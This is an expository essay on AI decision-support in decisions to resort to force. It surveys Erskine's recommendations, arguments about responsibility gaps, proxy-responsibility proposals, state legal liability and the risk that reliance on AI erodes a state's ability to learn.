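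In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) accepts that some just war principles look well suited to this kind of calculation and examines two: the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success and a newer principle about the probability of escalation. Both depend on how likely an outcome is, and AI systems produce probabilities. But Renic argues that the false confidence of such systems dulls people's sense of the tragedy of violence and is likely to lead to more imprudent and immoral uses of force.

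A forecast might also prevent a war by predicting that the war would fail or that sanctions would work. In the policy report Erskine prepared, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear. So Erskine's claim that false certainty makes war look more permissible overall isn't obviously true. Her best answer is probably that the rules forbid war unless a state can justify an exception. Doubt therefore normally counts against going to war, and anything that removes doubt without good reason weakens restraint. This answer is persuasive for pre-emptive attacks, but less so where a forecast mainly makes leaders more aware of the losses a war would bring.

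### Erskine's four recommendations

Erskine's policy brief makes four recommendations:

1. Teach political and military leaders how decision-support systems work and where they fail, and present their outputs as "data-driven guesses".
2. State explicitly that responsibility for going to war remains with a state's leaders and its executive and legislative bodies, and that advice from AI neither moves nor dilutes it.
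3. Design the systems so that nobody easily mistakes them for responsible agents. Designers should avoid human-like features, build in warnings about the systems' limits, and add cues that remind users of their own role.
4. Establish "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", which are extra duties about whether, when and how to use AI in decisions on war.

Erskine's "supplementary" responsibilities are further duties that would fall to the same leaders and states that must already avoid unjust wars. These duties are meant to keep AI from undermining that effort. Erskine does not add AI systems to those who can bear responsibility. One such duty might be to have analysts write their own assessment before they see the system's forecast. In her 2024 article on moral agency, Erskine also includes the design measures in the third recommendation among these responsibilities.

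The experiments give some support to the first and third recommendations, but also suggest they could have side effects. Dobos and colleagues think their warning about faulty labels may have led cadets to ignore even the accurate labels. Explanations reduced distrust among the Israeli personnel, so a more transparent system may influence its users more. That would be welcome if the system is good and people examine its reasons, as the study suggests they did, but Erskine can't assume that transparency will make people rely on AI less.

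Her brief does not ask states to keep AI out of these decisions. Jenny L. Davis, a sociologist who contributed to the same policy report, recommends that they prohibit the automation of decisions to use force and make senior experts central to those decisions. The two proposals are compatible, and Davis's would be easier to check, because an inspector can more easily verify who has the authority to decide than whether that person feels responsible. Erskine also submitted a shorter version of the project's recommendations to the UN Secretary-General.

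## Whether anyone is left to blame: responsibility gaps and the proposed answers

Erskine thinks that people and states remain responsible for an AI-assisted war, and that the danger is that they will believe otherwise. An older, bleaker argument holds that after some harms involving AI, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

An invented case helps to compare the two views. A government uses a decision-support system that estimates, from satellite images, radio traffic and news reports, how likely its neighbour is to attack. One day it puts the chance of an attack within four days at 93 per cent. The cabinet meets for two hours, and the prime minister orders a strike on the neighbour's airbases, which kills 400 people. Documents later prove that the neighbour was only holding an exercise. Engineers never find out why the system mistook it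 for an invasion, and no official could have traced the error beforehand.

### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual matters because the operator learns from it what to expect, and so has control.

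Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules while they are in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross, uses those records to steer, and drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning procedure, but the rover based its decision on experience it gathered on Mars. A more careful programmer could not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

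Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled rover in a sandstorm, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, in serious areas such as medical diagnosis, and that people will not give the machines up.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers about its limits, and they can no more control what it learns than parents can control their grown children. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot be held responsible for what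 they do.

Together, Matthias and Sparrow give an argument with four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system may lack that control and foresight.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the system itself.
4. Some harms will therefore leave nobody to blame.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He holds that fighters owe it to their enemies, at a minimum, that someone can be held responsible for each death, and these weapons make that impossible.

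Sparrow's aircraft chooses whom to kill, whereas the system in the false-forecast case only produces a number. Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each use of force would avoid the problem for a while. But he thought a version of it returns whenever that person depends on AI for the facts, as when a fighter pilot relies on a display that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The prime minister is in much the same position, but she has days to decide instead of seconds.

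### What Erskine's view leaves open

In the policy report that Erskine prepared, the term "responsibility gap" appears only in the contribution by Mitja Sienknecht, a researcher at the European University Viadrina in Germany. In her own brief, Erskine warns of misplaced responsibility instead. The difference matters for government policy because training and warning labels can remind leaders that they are responsible, but can't close a gap in which nobody deserves blame.

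Erskine agrees with the third step of the gap argument, and her conditions for blame resemble the first step. To reject the conclusion, she has to dispute the second step.

Erskine distinguishes duty from blame. The prime minister had a duty not to start an unjust war, and buying software did not change that. But whether the prime minister deserves blame for the strike depends on what she could have known and done, because Erskine accepts that a moral agent may have an excuse. Erskine's theory therefore allows that nobody is to blame, even if the software relieved nobody of a duty. She has good reasons for denying that blame can pass to a machine, but they don't guarantee that some person or state deserves it instead.

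### Control over the strike and control over the forecast

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the second step of the argument for a gap in particular, because he thinks the argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and that a superior can be responsible because they are in command.

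This reply works even better for decision support. The prime minister could not control the forecast, but she fully controlled the strike, since no bomb would have fallen without her order. The remaining question is what she could have foreseen.

Officials could have known that an error was likely, even if none of them could have traced it. A driver who speeds through fog can't know which bend hides a stopped lorry, but is still to blame for hitting it. The cabinet could have asked how often this system had been wrong, whether the "93 per cent" allowed for the many false alarms that rare events produce, and whether anyone had telephoned the neighbour. If nobody asked, the cabinet was negligent, so there is no responsibility gap.

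Now suppose the government did all of this. It had tested the system for years, a separate team of analysts reached the same conclusion, and the neighbour did not pick up the phone. The strike then looks like an honest mistake. The gap argument is hardest to answer in this case, but the case does not require AI, because human spies can also mislead a careful government.

One response comes from Filler, who draws on Michael Walzer to argue that decisions to harm leave a "moral remainder" even when they are justified. The prime minister might not deserve punishment, but she would still owe the victims an admission, an explanation and probably compensation. That would meet part of Sparrow's demand, since he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But they would learn little from her explanation if she didn't know why the system produced that number.

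### Developers, integrators and users

Other people handle a forecast before it reaches leaders. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) distinguish three groups: developers, who create the system; integrators, who fit it into the existing work of the armed forces and government; and users, from advisers to civilian leaders, who act on its results. They think people overlook integrators, especially when the integrators do their job well.

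Their examples include the Signal group chat in which senior American officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen. The group accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored the wrong number for a contact, and nobody had adapted the phone and the app to such a sensitive use.

In the false-forecast case, a developer may have trained the system on too few military exercises. An integrator may have designed a screen that showed one large percentage and hid the range of uncertainty. A senior analyst may have cut the time for checking. In the policy report, the engineers Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams point out that people shape the design, training, limits and use of these systems, and that describing AI as if it were human makes this easy to forget. They want governments to document in advance what the system does and what each person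 working with it must do, and they suggest an independent regulator to check the risk assessments.

With such records, an investigator might find several people at fault instead of none. But their faults may not add up to blame for the war. This is a version of what political theorists call the problem of many hands. Erskine's claim that sharing a task reduces nobody's responsibility applies only to agents who act together deliberately, and the developer did not deliberately help to start an unjust war. She may deserve blame for careless testing, but that is much less serious than blame for 400 deaths.

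The invented case is also unusually easy to investigate, because documents prove the forecast wrong. Müller and colleagues note that a pre-emptive strike based on an AI reading of troop movements is almost impossible to check afterwards. If the neighbour had destroyed its files, the government could have claimed for decades that it had prevented an invasion.

### When the state is responsible in law

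Legal responsibility offers another way to fill the gap, because a state can break international law even if no individual official deserves punishment. Ashley Deeks argues in Erskine's policy report that an AI error leading to the use of force will probably count as a wrongful act by the state. The exceptions are an honest and objectively reasonable mistake by the state, or a recognised circumstance that removes the wrongfulness, such as an irresistible event beyond the state's control.

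The law on mistaken self-defence is unsettled. On one possible reading of the UN Charter, a state that strikes in self-defence when nobody has attacked it breaks the law, however careful it was, but states have not clearly adopted that reading. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake about the facts, and several other governments seemed to agree.

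Deeks thinks a state that relies on AI should train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and protect it against tampering. She also favours checks such as having friendly experts try to hack the system and running it against an opposing one. The state would have to prove that its mistake was reasonable. If the government in the false-forecast case could not do so, it would be legally responsible for the strike, and nobody would need to find a guilty engineer. If a third country had corrupted the data to provoke the strike, that country might be responsible too, but the government would still have to show that it had guarded the system properly.

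This narrows the gap considerably but does not quite close it. A government that passed all of Deeks's tests might have committed no wrongful act, though it might still have to pay for the damage. Legal responsibility also differs from moral blame, so a court ruling against the government would not by itself support Erskine's claim that states are moral agents.

### Does an opaque system reduce what its user can answer for?

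Erskine claims that people should expect more of those who use AI. This assumes that AI helps its users foresee more, which an opaque system may not do. A human analyst who predicts an invasion can cite evidence such as fuel trucks and cancelled leave, and a minister can question each item. If a system produces only a percentage, the minister may have a better prediction but know less about the reasons for it.

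Most people can't explain how a thermometer works, but they trust it because it has been right thousands of times. An opaque forecasting system could earn trust in the same way, but no system has a long record of correctly predicting invasions of one state by another, because there are too few invasions. The prime minister therefore lacks both an explanation and a track record, and this is the weakest point in Erskine's claim that the tool has increased the prime minister's foresight.

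One reply is that the government chose to rely on the system. A government that buys a tool it can't question, and then bases a war on it, can hardly plead ignorance, because it brought that ignorance on itself. Matthias rejects the idea that a human expert could check a machine's diagnoses, because his example is a machine for remote clinics with no such expert. A national government has experts, and four days is long enough to consult them. In the false-forecast case, then, the system's opacity looks more like a reason for caution than an excuse.

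The reply is less convincing for junior staff. An analyst whose superiors have told her to use the system, and who has ten minutes to review its output, did not really choose to rely on it. The reply is also weaker if the system has usually outperformed human analysts, since ignoring it might then be the reckless choice. Opacity can reduce one person's blame while increasing the blame of whoever decided to deploy the system.

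Better explanations from the software would help a minister question it, but they would not settle who was supposed to do so. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to the policy report, argues that technical explanations will not resolve concerns about accountability.

### Proxy responsibility

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. If the prime minister signed such an undertaking before the forecasting system went into service, she would have a strong motive to test it. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy, just as paying for a fire doesn't make an insurer guilty of starting it.

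In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes a more elaborate arrangement called proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for decisions made by another actor, or by a machine, that cannot bear it. Sienknecht starts from the position that AI systems are not moral agents, and that opacity and the problem of many hands prevent anyone from pinning a machine's decision on one individual. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), a conference paper on the same idea, adds that the web of these relationships must become denser as machines become more autonomous.

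Since several institutions usually shape a decision on war, Sienknecht wants an institution to organise these relationships. *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025) proposes dividing the decision into separate parts and adding an "AI department" that connects the institutions involved. The policy report describes it as an AI oversight body:

| | Sienknecht's proposal |
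|---|---|
| Members | Experts from civil society, law, ethics and technology, together with integrators, developers and decision-makers |
| Place | Alongside other units in the military's structure, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems |
| Role | To advise those who decide on the use of force, offer ethical guidance and provide democratic oversight |

In the false-forecast case, one member of the body might have had to confirm that the training data included military exercises, and another to confirm that the cabinet saw the rate of false alarms. If either had skipped the check, an investigator would know whom to ask. The body would give particular people a duty to know certain things, rather than discover blame that already existed. They could then less often excuse a failure by saying that nobody could have known. Assigning these duties is the most promising part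 of the proposal, and it fits Sienknecht's claim that the body creates the preconditions for holding individuals responsible.

The body only advises, so its members could not stop a strike. If they must answer for one anyway, they have responsibility without control, which Matthias and Sparrow considered unjust. A veto would give them control, but it would also let an unelected committee block a country from defending itself. A middle course would make members answerable only for the quality of their checks and leave the prime minister answerable for the war. That would be fair, but members would no longer be responsible for the machine's decision in the full sense of Sienknecht's definition.

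The body could be an institutional moral agent, depending on how a government sets it up. A permanent office that votes, publishes its findings and revises its methods could meet Erskine's five conditions. A panel that ministers summon in a crisis, where each expert gives a separate opinion, would not meet them. It would be more like the G7, and any responsibility would belong to its members individually.

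Even a permanent oversight body could be used to shift blame. The prime minister could say that the body had approved the system, and the body could reply that it had only given advice. Developers and decision-makers would also sit on the body, so they would be scrutinising their own work. The 2025 conference paper concedes that "a substitute is never as good as the original" and promises safeguards. A useful one would be a public rule that the body's approval is no defence for leaders who order a strike.

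### Can a state lose the ability to learn?

Erskine and Jenny L. Davis (2025) turn from the blame for one decision to what happens to a state that comes to rely on AI for many of them. They expect decision-support systems to spread through ministries and military staffs until they are part of how the state decides. This could weaken the state's ability to learn from its conduct in four ways:

- Information starts to travel by new routes, which breaks established chains of command and the reviews that went with them, at least for a time.
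- Officials can point to a system's output as a reason for a decision, but they can't reconstruct how the system reached it.
- Deference to computers becomes official procedure, for example when a ministry shortens the time for checking forecasts until the checks seem pointless.
- Systems that learn from past data make the state more attached to what it has done before and less able to see options without a precedent.

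Erskine and Davis call the result "institutional atrophy". They think it would make a state less responsive to outside criticism, and that if it happened in many states, the international rules against starting wars could decay.

Their example of healthy learning is Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, announced it in 2009, and its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, published the report in 2016. The report found, among other things, that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how information and advice reached ministers, and how the government could change a strategy that was going wrong.

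An inquiry into the false forecast could establish who was in the room, what number they saw and how long they talked, but not why the number was 93. Without knowing whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the way people used it, investigators would struggle to recommend the right reform.

Software can make some kinds of review easier, though. Investigators can rerun a forecasting system without the radio traffic and see whether the forecast changes, which they can't do with a minister's judgement. Erskine and Davis acknowledge that algorithmic outputs leave a record, but consider this openness superficial. The third of their four changes is the most worrying because it doesn't depend on the system being opaque. A state that has abolished its checks won't run such tests even when they would work. Yee-Kuang Heng, another contributor to the policy report, recommends giving some officials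 the permanent job of challenging AI-assisted analysis, which would address that danger directly.

This is a prediction, and Britain's failure over Iraq happened without modern AI. But if the prediction is right, it raises a problem for Erskine's own theory. She counts states as moral agents partly because they can evaluate their reasons and reform themselves. A state with severe institutional atrophy would lose some of that ability, even though it kept its name, ministries and seat at the UN.

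A state that had let its judgement decline would probably still qualify as a moral agent. Erskine's threshold is modest, and she includes dictatorships, many of which never hold an honest inquiry. Neglecting an ability is also different from lacking it. As long as a parliament could order an inquiry, restore the checks or switch the AI system off, the state would remain a moral agent and could deserve blame for the decline.

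The case is harder if, a generation later, no official knows how to assess a threat without the system, and procedure leaves no time to question its forecasts. The state could still reconsider its tax policy, so it would remain a moral agent, but it could no longer evaluate its reasons for going to war. Since Erskine requires an agent to have the specific competence to avoid a wrong, the state might have an excuse for the war itself. It would then be to blame for the earlier decision to let that competence go. But if the competence was lost through hundreds of small changes in procedure, there may have been no such decision, and the responsibility gap would reappear in the state, the agent Erskine relies on most. If the state fell below her threshold for moral agency, responsibility would return to its individual leaders, as it does when a state collapses, and they would have little idea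 how to judge a threat for themselves.
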